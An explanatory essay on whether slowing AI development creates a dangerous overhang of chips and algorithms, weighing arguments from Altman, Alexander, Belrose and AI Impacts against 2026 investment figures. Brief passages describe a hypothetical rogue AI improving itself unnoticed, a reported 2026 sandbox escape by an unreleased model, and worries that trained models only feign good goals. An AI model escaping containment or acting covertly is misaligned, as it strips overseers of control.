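# Does Slowing AI Create a Dangerous Overhang of Compute and Algorithms?

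## What is an overhang, and why might a slowdown create one?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is a stock of unused inputs, mostly computer chips and methods for training AI on them, that could make AI systems more capable quickly once somebody uses it. The idea is the basis of an argument against slowing AI down. If governments or companies hold back the most capable systems for a year or two, chip production and research may continue, and developers may then catch up in a rush when the restraint ends. People who find this likely conclude that steady progress is safer than a halt followed by a jump. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a version of this argument in a public statement in 2023.

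### Training, compute and algorithms

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A developer builds such a system in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text and other data for weeks or months. After each small batch of data, the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs improve slightly. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. In a comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman for the research group AI Impacts, a reader guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run a copy.

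*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the processing power, hardware and computing capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the largest runs take more than 10²⁵ of them. Larger runs have tended to produce better models. Scaling laws describe this pattern with fitted curves that show how a model's errors fall as compute, data and model size grow.

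Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, such as model design, training procedure and choice of data. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If a developer can reproduce last year's model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled, and each chip does the work of three. To show how large the gains can be, LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a glossary entry on a web forum about reasoning and AI, cites a case from outside AI that a council of scientific advisers to the US president reported in 2010. Computers solved a benchmark problem in production planning 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

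Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Writers disagree about when it starts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) established much of the vocabulary, counts from the arrival of human-level machine intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, counts from an earlier point, when AI is still below human level but already speeds up progress.

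### What can pile up

A compute overhang is a stock of chips and data centres that developers could use for larger training runs than they now carry out. Older texts call it a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' working definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by enlarging their training runs. An overhang in this sense is naturally measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer could start one of 10²⁷ at short notice, the overhang is one order of magnitude.

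An algorithmic overhang is a set of methods that would raise capability but that nobody has applied at scale, either because a rule forbids it or because nobody has looked hard enough to find them. Suppose a government caps the size of training runs. Researchers can still test new designs on small models below the cap and publish what works. The designs that would most improve large models then go unused at that scale until larger training runs are allowed. An algorithmic overhang is harder to measure than a stock of chips because it includes undiscovered ideas, and nobody knows how easy those are to find.

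Unspent money can also create an overhang. A developer that spends a tenth of what its investors would give it could make its next training run larger without waiting for chips to get cheaper, provided that chips are for sale. How much capability the money would buy is uncertain. AI Impacts describes two deliberately crude models, and the truth lies somewhere between them. In one, a developer can convert any sum efficiently into training compute, and capability depends only on training compute. In the other, spending on runs much larger than any past run is almost worthless, because nobody yet knows how to do them well.

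Some ways of slowing AI don't build up unused compute and algorithms. A tax that makes compute more expensive, or secrecy that keeps ideas from spreading, reduces the inputs available to developers. A cap on the size of training runs is the clearest example of a policy that might create an overhang, because it restricts how developers use their inputs without reducing the supply.

### Where the term comes from

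The term was in use before *Superintelligence* popularized it. Sandberg (2010) used "hardware overhang" in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses a forecast common among AI pioneers that cheap hardware will soon match the brain, that software will follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060.

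Sandberg's post compares a hardware bottleneck with a software one. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. Little computing power is left for further copies, and growth from there can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If researchers instead lack the insight to write the software, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving for years while they search for the right program. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or fast ones, or big ones. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would probably be gradual and a late one sharp, and found it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

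He drew two opposite policy lessons from this. One was to remove the software obstacles early, while hardware was still scarce. The other was to slow the hardware, though he asked who would want to slow Moore's law, the long-running trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years. Concern about an overhang could therefore support slowing down as well as speeding up.

Wood (2011), in *Future technology*, reports a talk in which Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, warned that hardware improves every year that the AI algorithm "remains unsolved", so the first AI would probably start on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, published a few months before Bostrom's book, described a "computing overhang" of cheap computing power on which newly invented human-level AIs could multiply until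 they outnumber people.

In the book itself the idea belongs to a theory of takeoff speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines apply to making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. A large supply of idle hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. A store of human writing that no AI has yet read would also lower it.

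One participant in the reading group wondered why a project on the verge of human-level AI would not already have bought more hardware, if hardware is cheap and helpful. In early versions of the idea, the reason was that nobody knew what program to run. That explanation fits poorly with present methods, in which developers improve their models partly by adding chips at every step. A pause would create a different reason, because developers would know how to use the chips but would not be allowed to.

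### Two meanings of one term

"Compute overhang" has come to have at least two meanings. The first is the inputs that developers leave unused before human-level AI exists, which affect how much larger the next training run could be. The second is the spare compute that a newly built human-level AI could use, which affects how many copies could run and how fast. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the second meaning, describing a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software. By 2023, AI Impacts had switched to the first meaning in its work on pauses.

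Whether there is a large compute overhang can depend on whether the term refers to spare compute for training or to compute that a new AI could exploit. Suppose developers have just trained the first human-level AI on 10,000 chips, practically all they could get. There is no large overhang in the first sense, because no larger training run is possible. But if each copy of the AI needs 8 chips, the same 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies the next day, which is a large overhang in the second sense.

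The reverse can happen too. Suppose a cap has held training runs to a hundredth of what the available chips allow, creating a large overhang for training. If the first human-level AI needs most of those chips to run a single copy, too few are left to run a population of copies, and there is no overhang in the later sense.

Whether faster development reduces an overhang depends on whether the overhang is in compute for training models or compute for running them. If a developer buys more chips and immediately uses them all for a larger training run, no spare compute is left for training. But once the run ends, those chips can run copies of the resulting model. The same purchase can therefore shrink the first kind of overhang and enlarge the second.

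People also use "overhang" in other ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this concept is useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim is empty until someone specifies the methods. A commenter on the post proposed separate names for overhangs before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The commenter defined the size of the overhang after AGI as how much more intelligence better algorithms could get from the compute that trained the first AGI. That quantity depends on software as well as on spare chips.

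### The argument in six links

The case against a pause rests mainly on the overhang for training. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes this overhang most plainly, but finds no good historical precedent for it. In the scenario, a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities lasts five years and then ends completely, while hardware improves throughout. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than anyone had used before it, and capability climbs steeply, perhaps discontinuously, until it is back on its old path. This scenario contains six separate claims.

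1. The inputs keep growing during the restraint. Factories go on producing more and better chips, and researchers go on finding better methods.
2. The additional inputs stay unused, in the sense that no developer applies them to frontier training.
3. The restraint ends. It may expire, a legislature may repeal it, a court may strike it down, or a developer may find a way around it.
4. Developers use the accumulated stock quickly, instead of returning to the pace at which they enlarged their runs before.
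5. Capability jumps as a result, or at least grows much faster than it did before the restraint.
6. The jump costs more safety than the waiting bought.

The conclusion needs all six claims. For example, if a restraint is permanent and nobody can evade it, the size of the stock doesn't matter, because no one will ever train on it. A wide range of outcomes is possible between the fourth and fifth claims, and AI Impacts describes the two extremes. At one, developers who resume work catch up to where they would have been without the pause. At the other, they resume at the old rate, so a one-year pause leaves capability permanently one year behind.

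The sixth claim compares two years of steady progress with a two-year pause followed by the same amount of progress all at once. The sudden jump gives safety researchers less time to study each new generation of models before the next appears, and gives governments and the public less time to adapt. AI Impacts adds that time is probably most valuable close to the arrival of very dangerous systems, because researchers then have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. A jump would shorten that period. These losses must be weighed against whatever people achieve during the pause in research, law or agreements between states.

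### A worked example

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the compute available for the largest training run doubles every six months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/6). A 12-month pause would therefore leave developers with 4 times the compute they had at the start, and a 24-month pause would leave them with 16 times as much. These overhangs are about 0.6 and 1.2 orders of magnitude.

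A slowdown creates the same kind of gap more gradually. If the rules allow the largest run to double once a year while supply still doubles every six months, then after 24 months the largest permitted run will have grown 4-fold and supply 16-fold, leaving a gap of a factor of 4.

| Months since the start | Growth in available compute | Gap under a pause | Gap under a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2× | 2× | 1.4× |
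| 12 | 4× | 4× | 2× |
| 24 | 16× | 16× | 4× |

In this example, developers reach 16 times the original amount of compute after 24 months with or without the pause, so the pause has not created any compute. The only difference is that they get there in one large step instead of passing through 2, 4 and 8 times the original amount on the way.

A 16-fold increase in compute also doesn't produce a 16-fold increase in capability. By the estimate in the comment that gave the chip numbers for GPT-4, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train, so 16 times the compute trains a model only four times as large. The benefit of size diminishes as well, since under the usual scaling laws each further reduction in error requires multiplying the compute. Sandberg made a cruder comparison in 2010, observing that a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had brought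 no comparable increase in machine intelligence. He wrote before large language models, and the link between compute and performance has become much tighter since, but it is still far from proportional.

Capability also has no agreed unit, so "four times as capable" has no definite meaning. A modest fall in a model's error rate may change little, or it may let the model finish a long task it used to fail, so the multiple of compute can understate or overstate the practical effect of a jump. Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If algorithmic efficiency had doubled during a 12-month pause and developers could apply every new method at once, the 4-fold gain in compute would equal an 8-fold gain with the old methods.

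Lack of practice would limit how much a developer gains from an overhang. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, and AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A company that goes straight to 16 times its previous scale after a 24-month pause has skipped the runs in between, so it hasn't learned from the mistakes it would have made and corrected in them.

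## Why do some people think faster progress now is safer?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known case for speed in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He considered how soon AGI might arrive (the timeline) and how quickly more powerful systems might follow it (the takeoff). A timeline can be short or long and a takeoff slow or fast, and Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

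He gave two reasons for preferring a short timeline. Coordination seemed easier, and takeoff seemed likely to be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave researchers more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and everyone else more time to adapt.

### Gradual change and speed

Most of the statement is about gradual change. OpenAI intended to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people used them, because it thought "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". People could then see the benefits and harms for themselves while the stakes were low, and governments could write rules for systems that already existed. Altman also wanted to avoid situations where developers have only one chance to get something right.

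But gradual release doesn't require speed. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that a company concerned only with gradual adjustment would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. To justify that pace, Altman also needed to claim that going slowly now makes the later stages go faster, which is the overhang argument.

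Altman didn't specify which overhang he meant. If he meant spare compute for larger training runs, a short timeline could leave more of it, since developers would reach AGI before they had spent all they could on chips. His claim makes more sense if he meant the compute that a finished AGI could use. If researchers stopped work for ten years while chips kept improving, and then built AGI almost at once, the available hardware would far exceed what the AGI needed, as in Sandberg's account of a late takeoff. The AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. An AGI built with the chips of 2023 would probably need a very large and conspicuous amount of hardware.

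That comparison, however, is with ten years of idleness. If AGI takes ten years because the research is hard, and researchers work throughout, they will use better chips and methods as these arrive, leaving fewer unused when AGI comes. A long timeline alone is therefore not enough to create the overhang that worried Altman.

Altman still expected that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced of them might at some point agree to limit the growth of training compute. He preferred to move fast early and slow down later. His later ambitions in chip production are hard to reconcile with the worry about compute, as *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argues. OpenAI's tone has also changed. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in a post reported by Fortune (2026),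 and wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

### How a short timeline might lead to a slow takeoff

People who make this argument can accept that a long timeline would be better than a short one if takeoff were equally slow in both cases, since it would give us more time before takeoff and just as much during it. They argue that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff is unlikely, because waiting tends to make takeoff faster.

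Alexander reconstructed one way that could happen. Suppose people can probably cope with an AI whose IQ is 200 but perhaps not with one whose IQ is 1,000. The most useful time for research is then the interval between the two, when the AI is dangerous enough to be worth studying and may still be willing to help. If researchers have worked hard beforehand, they have already found most of the easy improvements in algorithms, and the AI can improve only by getting more compute. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion for bigger ones, and other people would probably notice if a rogue AI ordered them. If researchers have done little, the AI could find the easy improvements and go from 200 to 1,000 on the machines it already has, without anybody noticing.

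The dangerous overhang in this scenario is mostly algorithmic, so only research into better algorithms reduces it, not buying chips faster. That research also brings the first dangerous AI closer.

Some people argue that faster progress now might make it easier to agree to slow down in the final stage of AI development, because that stage would come while there were still few developers. In 2023, only a handful of companies were building frontier AI. All were Western, and most of their leaders acknowledged that AI could be catastrophic. Training also took so much compute that everyone knew which companies were doing it. With time, commercial rewards could attract more companies, Chinese developers could catch up, and cheaper chips could make projects harder to detect.

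A company might also want to save its lead over less careful rivals. If it is two years ahead, slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years with today's weak models before the rivals catch up, while slowing down just before dangerous systems appear would give them two more years with much stronger models. The company can use its lead only once, so on this reasoning it should go at full speed until dangerous systems are close.

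Alexander doubted that such leads last. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and small start-ups soon matched DALL-E, its image generator. He thought OpenAI's research had moved everyone forward without giving anyone a commanding lead. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Altman's post argued that short timelines might help coordination if developers worked hard at it, but that ChatGPT's release had both shortened timelines and intensified the race.

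A developer can reach AGI sooner by working faster, but it can't simply choose a slow takeoff. If takeoff speed depends mainly on how much an AI can improve its own software, and only slightly on the chips and methods accumulated beforehand, then hurrying reduces the time before AGI and adds almost no time after it.

### Trading early time for late time

The drawback of faster progress is easier to see than the benefit. It leaves less time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their expected date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2043 to 2031. By that forecast, alignment researchers had about 8 years left instead of 20. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but he was still worried that the expected date had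 moved closer.

Some people make a more modest case for speed. They accept that acceleration may be harmful on balance, but argue that simple counts of lost years overstate the harm. If a developer makes present AI one year more advanced than it would otherwise have been, dangerous AI arrives less than a year sooner, because it also depends on slower processes that the advance only partly speeds up. Investors increase their spending in stages, chipmakers design new generations of chips, students train as researchers, and companies turn models into products. If dangerous AI arrives half a year sooner, the developer has given up one year before AI reaches its present level and gained half a year between that level and dangerous AI.

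Early time here means the time before AI reaches some more advanced level, and late time means the time from then until AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If AI would normally reach the more advanced level 2 years from now and become that dangerous 6 years from now, there are 2 early years and 4 late ones. With the acceleration, it reaches the level in 1 year and becomes that dangerous in 5.5, which leaves 1 early year and 4.5 late ones.

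If a year of early time is worth 1 unit of preparation and a year of late time is worth *w* units, acceleration changes the total from 2 + 4*w* to 1 + 4.5*w*, which is an improvement only if *w* is greater than 2. For example, the total rises from 14 to 14.5 if *w* is 3, but falls from 8 to 7.75 if *w* is 1.5.

More generally, let *c* be the fraction of the lost early time that returns as late time. A year of acceleration costs 1 unit and returns *c* × *w*, so it pays only if

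*w* > 1 / *c*

| Fraction recovered (*c*) | Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | A late year must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 years | 4 early years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 2 early years |
| 0.75 | 0.25 years | 1.33 early years |
| 1 | no time at all | 1 early year |

A pause makes the opposite trade, adding a year of early time and giving up *c* years of late time. By this measure, it is worthwhile when *w* is less than 1/*c*.

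The size of *c* depends on what drives progress. If advances come at random and each one builds on the last, an extra advance today brings every later milestone forward by the full amount, and *c* is 0. If progress instead follows a trend that depends on slow-moving inputs such as chip supply, a developer that gets ahead of the trend must wait for the inputs to catch up, and *c* is close to 1. The true value is probably in between, and one half is only a plausible guess.

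How much early research hastens dangerous AI also depends on the kind of research. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is an obvious idea that takes little preparation. If nobody had tried it by 2023, somebody would have soon afterwards, so using it early should have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Research that needs years of groundwork is more likely to bring that date forward, because nobody could quickly catch up if it hadn't been done.

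Whether the same formula favors acceleration depends on when it happens. If GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had existed in 2010, AI might have reached its early-2023 level by about 2018. Progress from there would have been slower because developers would already have been doing bigger training runs and would have used up the easy improvements. Society would also have had more time to respond. Some safety researchers who accept this reasoning tentatively think that faster progress was good until about GPT-3 and has probably been harmful since. But if really good safety work became possible only with much stronger models, faster progress in 2023 was good on balance.

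Other researchers put the turning point earlier, at GPT-2, and dispute that AI was always going to take its present form. They think the success of OpenAI's early language models drew the whole field towards large, general systems, when it might have developed smaller, more specialised ones that would have been easier to make safe. If they are right, acceleration affected what kind of AI people built as well as when they built it, and no comparison of early and late years includes that harm.

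### Is late time worth more?

AI Impacts gave the main reason to value time late in AI development, which is that researchers then have stronger models to work with. Someone working on the safety of industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about present AI. In 2023 researchers could study how to stop a chatbot from using offensive language, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing weapons, and they had to hope that some of what they learned would carry over. Some safety researchers guess that most of their field's work so far is worth less than a tenth as much as work done shortly before a catastrophe.

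If *w* were 10, acceleration would be worthwhile even if developers recovered only slightly more than a tenth of the time. But the guess compares present work with work done at the very end, and not all the recovered time comes then. Much of it may come in years when models are only a little stronger than today's and *w* is much lower.

Late time could also be more productive because AI does some of the work. Each generation of models could help researchers test and correct the next, and checking a proposed solution is often easier than finding one. OpenAI's figures offer some evidence of this, though they are self-reported and cover AI research in general rather than safety research specifically. According to Fortune, the company measured more experiments per researcher in mid-August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But people still had to intervene at least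 once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents between four and eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. Agents that help with safety also speed up capability work, which shortens late time.

Public attention is likely to grow too. Legislators usually respond to problems they can see, and companies spend more on safety as the danger gets closer. Alexander described the hope that an AI would do something frightening but limited, perhaps killing a few people with a drone, and that governments and scientists would then take the threat seriously. A warning five years before extremely dangerous AI arrives would help much more than one five months before. But attention can also increase the danger, since awareness of what AI might do has already led some people to build it faster.

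Some kinds of preparation take many years, no matter how many people join in at the end. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten times as many researchers can't complete ten years of experiments in one year. Theoretical work may take years of false starts, and governments need time to draft a law, pass it and train the staff who will enforce it. An early year may be worth more than a late one for this kind of work, because it has to start early to finish in time.

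The value of extra time later also depends on how much researchers already have to study. The researchers Alexander consulted in 2023 told him existing models kept them fully occupied. They could probably have done better work with more advanced models, but most wanted to understand the current ones before the next generation came out. One thought the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

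Alexander's most general objection was that a lot has to go right later. Companies that hurried when the stakes were low would have to become careful as the stakes rose, and use their lead for safety instead of profitable products. Governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. To include this doubt in the formula, suppose late time is worth three times as much as early time if people use it well and nothing if they don't, with even odds. Its expected value is then 1.5 times that of early time, less than the 2 times needed when half the time comes back.

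### The case against a pause

Someone can oppose a pause without wanting anyone to speed up. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay for an online debate about pausing, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a halt would make safety research worse and takeoff faster.

The argument about research is that it depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to watch how a model behaves, choose a correction and try again. A pause in 2023 would have restricted them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence of the effect this would have, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading centre of this work, later admitted that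 its efforts had failed.

Those years are a poor guide to a pause, because researchers during a pause would still have the strongest models built before it. A halt in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, and Alexander's contacts were already busy with weaker systems. Research might slow after a few years as researchers ran out of useful experiments, but it wouldn't go back to pure theory.

Readers of the essay also questioned whether alignment was going as well as Belrose believed. Developers had made chatbots polite and helpful mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One commenter argued that this might only teach a model to play a nicer character without adopting that character's goals. On that view, the failure of older theoretical work showed that the problem is hard, not that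 newer methods would solve it. Belrose answered that a model has adopted a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, which researchers can test. Such tests would miss a danger that appears only in stronger systems, which is what most worries supporters of a pause.

Belrose's optimism weakens the case for a pause, since extra time is less valuable if alignment is easy. As another commenter observed, it also weakens the case against a pause, because any interference with alignment research would then do less damage.

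Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, each system is only modestly stronger than the last, and developers can use well-tested models to help align the new one, whereas in a fast takeoff the new system may be far more capable than any AI they trust. Belrose considered even "kinda discontinuous" progress considerably more dangerous than smooth progress, and expected takeoff to be slow unless a pause interfered.

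Belrose's essay assumes that chip research continues during the pause, since most proposals in 2023 didn't cover it. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all of that improvement. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay for the same debate, likewise warned that capabilities might "jump up almost overnight", and by more after a longer pause. Lifting the pause in stages would help, but Belrose doubted that governments would keep to a careful schedule. Even if they did, the hardware developers could legally use would improve faster during those stages than without a pause.

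These figures describe very long pauses. With the same doubling time, a one-year pause produces an improvement of only about 1.3 times, and a two-year pause about 1.7 times. A larger jump after a short pause has to come from more chips, more money or better algorithms, which the calculation leaves out. Belrose expects a slow takeoff because compute has diminishing returns. Those diminishing returns also apply to compute saved up during a pause, so they make the jump smaller.

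Critics of the essay disputed its assumption that a pause would stop progress for a while and then end with every limit removed. Many supporters see a pause as a step towards lasting international rules, under which developers could build stronger systems only after showing that they were safe. Belrose replied that people should judge the pause that governments are likely to adopt, and that a worldwide agreement was very unlikely. This disagreement is largely about politics, so knowing the size of the overhang wouldn't resolve it.

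Another objection is that takeoff may be quite fast even without a pause, since AI already helps to improve AI. Progress would then accelerate with or without a pause, so a pause would add less danger than a comparison with steady progress suggests. Some pauses might also never end in a sudden jump in capabilities. If governments stopped training runs just below the level of AGI, developers might still reach it gradually by improving algorithms and letting existing models compute for longer on each problem. The limit on training would stay in place, so nobody would suddenly use the stored-up compute for a much larger training run.

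Belrose was less opposed to slowing AI in general than to a moratorium, and thought a slowdown would cause a milder form of the same problem. Belrose also supported rules that take effect when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model.

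## Do chips keep piling up while frontier training is held back?

The overhang argument depends on the supply of chips continuing to grow during a pause. Falling prices alone would add little in a year or two, but investment has grown fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested roughly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to the German investor report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). Companies might not keep spending this much if they couldn't train larger models.

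Suppose governments ban any training run larger than the largest so far, but let developers go on selling their existing models and training smaller ones. Compute could still grow from three sources:

- chips that companies have already ordered and data centres they are already building
- new investment that companies decide on after the pause begins
- cheaper computation, as better chips or lower prices make each dollar go further

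Deliveries on existing orders would hardly change at first, because buyers have signed contracts and builders have started work. New investment could fall within weeks, but that would take a year or more to affect the number of working chips. Chip designs would respond slowest, since engineers work on each generation for years before it goes on sale.

### How much is already on the way

A project's lead time is the time from planning it to putting it to use. The research group Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with a developer's investment in compute.

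| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

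On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, though individual projects can differ a lot. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Epoch AI puts the lead time of Meta's planned Hyperion site at four to five years.

If a data centre takes 18 months to build, every one due to open within 18 months of the start of a pause is already under construction when the pause begins. A one-year pause would therefore end before a fall in orders had much effect on the stock of chips, whereas nearly everything on order would be delivered before a five-year pause ended.

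Chips are less certain than buildings to keep piling up during a pause. A developer that orders chips only half a year ahead could finish a data centre during a pause and leave it partly empty. But by late 2026 the chip industry had made commitments much further ahead. Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. By late October it had promised its suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About 70% of that falls due by the end of January 2028. The total had been $119 billion six months earlier, so much less would have been on order if a pause had begun in the spring of 2026.

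Nvidia's customers have made long-term commitments too. At the end of September, Google's parent company Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur about half by the end of 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. These sums shouldn't be added together, because Anthropic rents chips from Google and both companies may be counting the same equipment.

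Some of the money for new data centres may never arrive. Large Wall Street firms promised about $500 billion in loans in August but had paid out nothing by late November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria*. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum, considered the industry's plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled, but thought companies could still renegotiate projects for 2029 and later. If he is right and a two-year pause began at the end of 2026, most of the growth planned for those two years would happen even if investors lost interest on the first day.

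### Would companies place new orders?

Some people object that AI progress itself drives the supply of chips. The LessWrong user yams, in *yams's shortform*, called the overhang argument nearly indefensible in a world where "AI progress has wildly accelerated chip manufacture". Successful models attract money for factories, data centres and power plants that nobody would otherwise have built. A pause removes part of the reason to build, so fewer chips are available when it ends than the old trend implies. A developer that hurries uses today's chips sooner, but also persuades investors to pay for more of them.

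Another person in the exchange pointed to the nuclear power plants that companies were trying to build or restart to supply data centres. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post the same person drafted in August 2023, argues at length that a pause would reduce spending on chip research, chip production and supporting infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. Any of these effects could slow developers when the pause ended.

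Investment since then fits this account. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) puts planned 2026 spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $730 billion. For 2027, analysts expected more than $1 trillion from the major data-centre operators, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). The analysts had raised their first estimates for that year by an average of 183%, compared with 33% in a typical year of the past decade. Anyone who extends this trend through a pause assumes that the boom would continue without the progress that started it.

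Readers of the 2023 post replied that training frontier models is only one use for AI chips. Customers would still want to run existing models during a pause, and many industries, such as robotics, had hardly begun to use those models. One reader added that chip production depends more on scarce factories and expertise than on demand. That still seems to hold, since Nvidia reported in November 2026 that customers wanted more chips than it could supply. In a shortage, a moderate fall in demand shortens the queue for chips without reducing output. The post's author instead concluded from the 2023 shortage that chipmakers who expand cautiously in a boom would be even more cautious once their largest customers cut back.

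Customer demand is growing. The market for cloud infrastructure (rented computing power) was 55% larger in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and its growth rate had risen for 12 quarters in a row, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers used new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

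But cloud revenue overstates the demand that would survive a pause, because AI developers are themselves large cloud customers and rent some of that capacity for training. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but only 27% went to serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The rest went to training, research and free users, among other things. Much of that use would continue under a ban on larger runs, since the ban would still allow smaller runs, research and free use. Anthropic could also pay for its existing compute out of sales, since it took in $17 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, but it would have less reason to keep buying more.

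It is less clear whether sales would keep growing without better models. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as in September and almost 20% below its target, according to a Guardian report cited in NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. The report linked the shortfall largely to the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. This suggests developers need impressive new models to keep sales growing. But competition may explain part of the shortfall, and under a ban that covered everyone, customers couldn't leave for a rival's much larger model.

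OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide a small test, though short pauses at one company reveal little about a long ban on all companies. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. After a further pause in September, chip shares fell and investors questioned the pace of construction, according to finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026), though other bad news also weighed on the market. Orders seem to have held up. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. Much of that revenue came from orders placed before the pauses, so a better sign is that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%.

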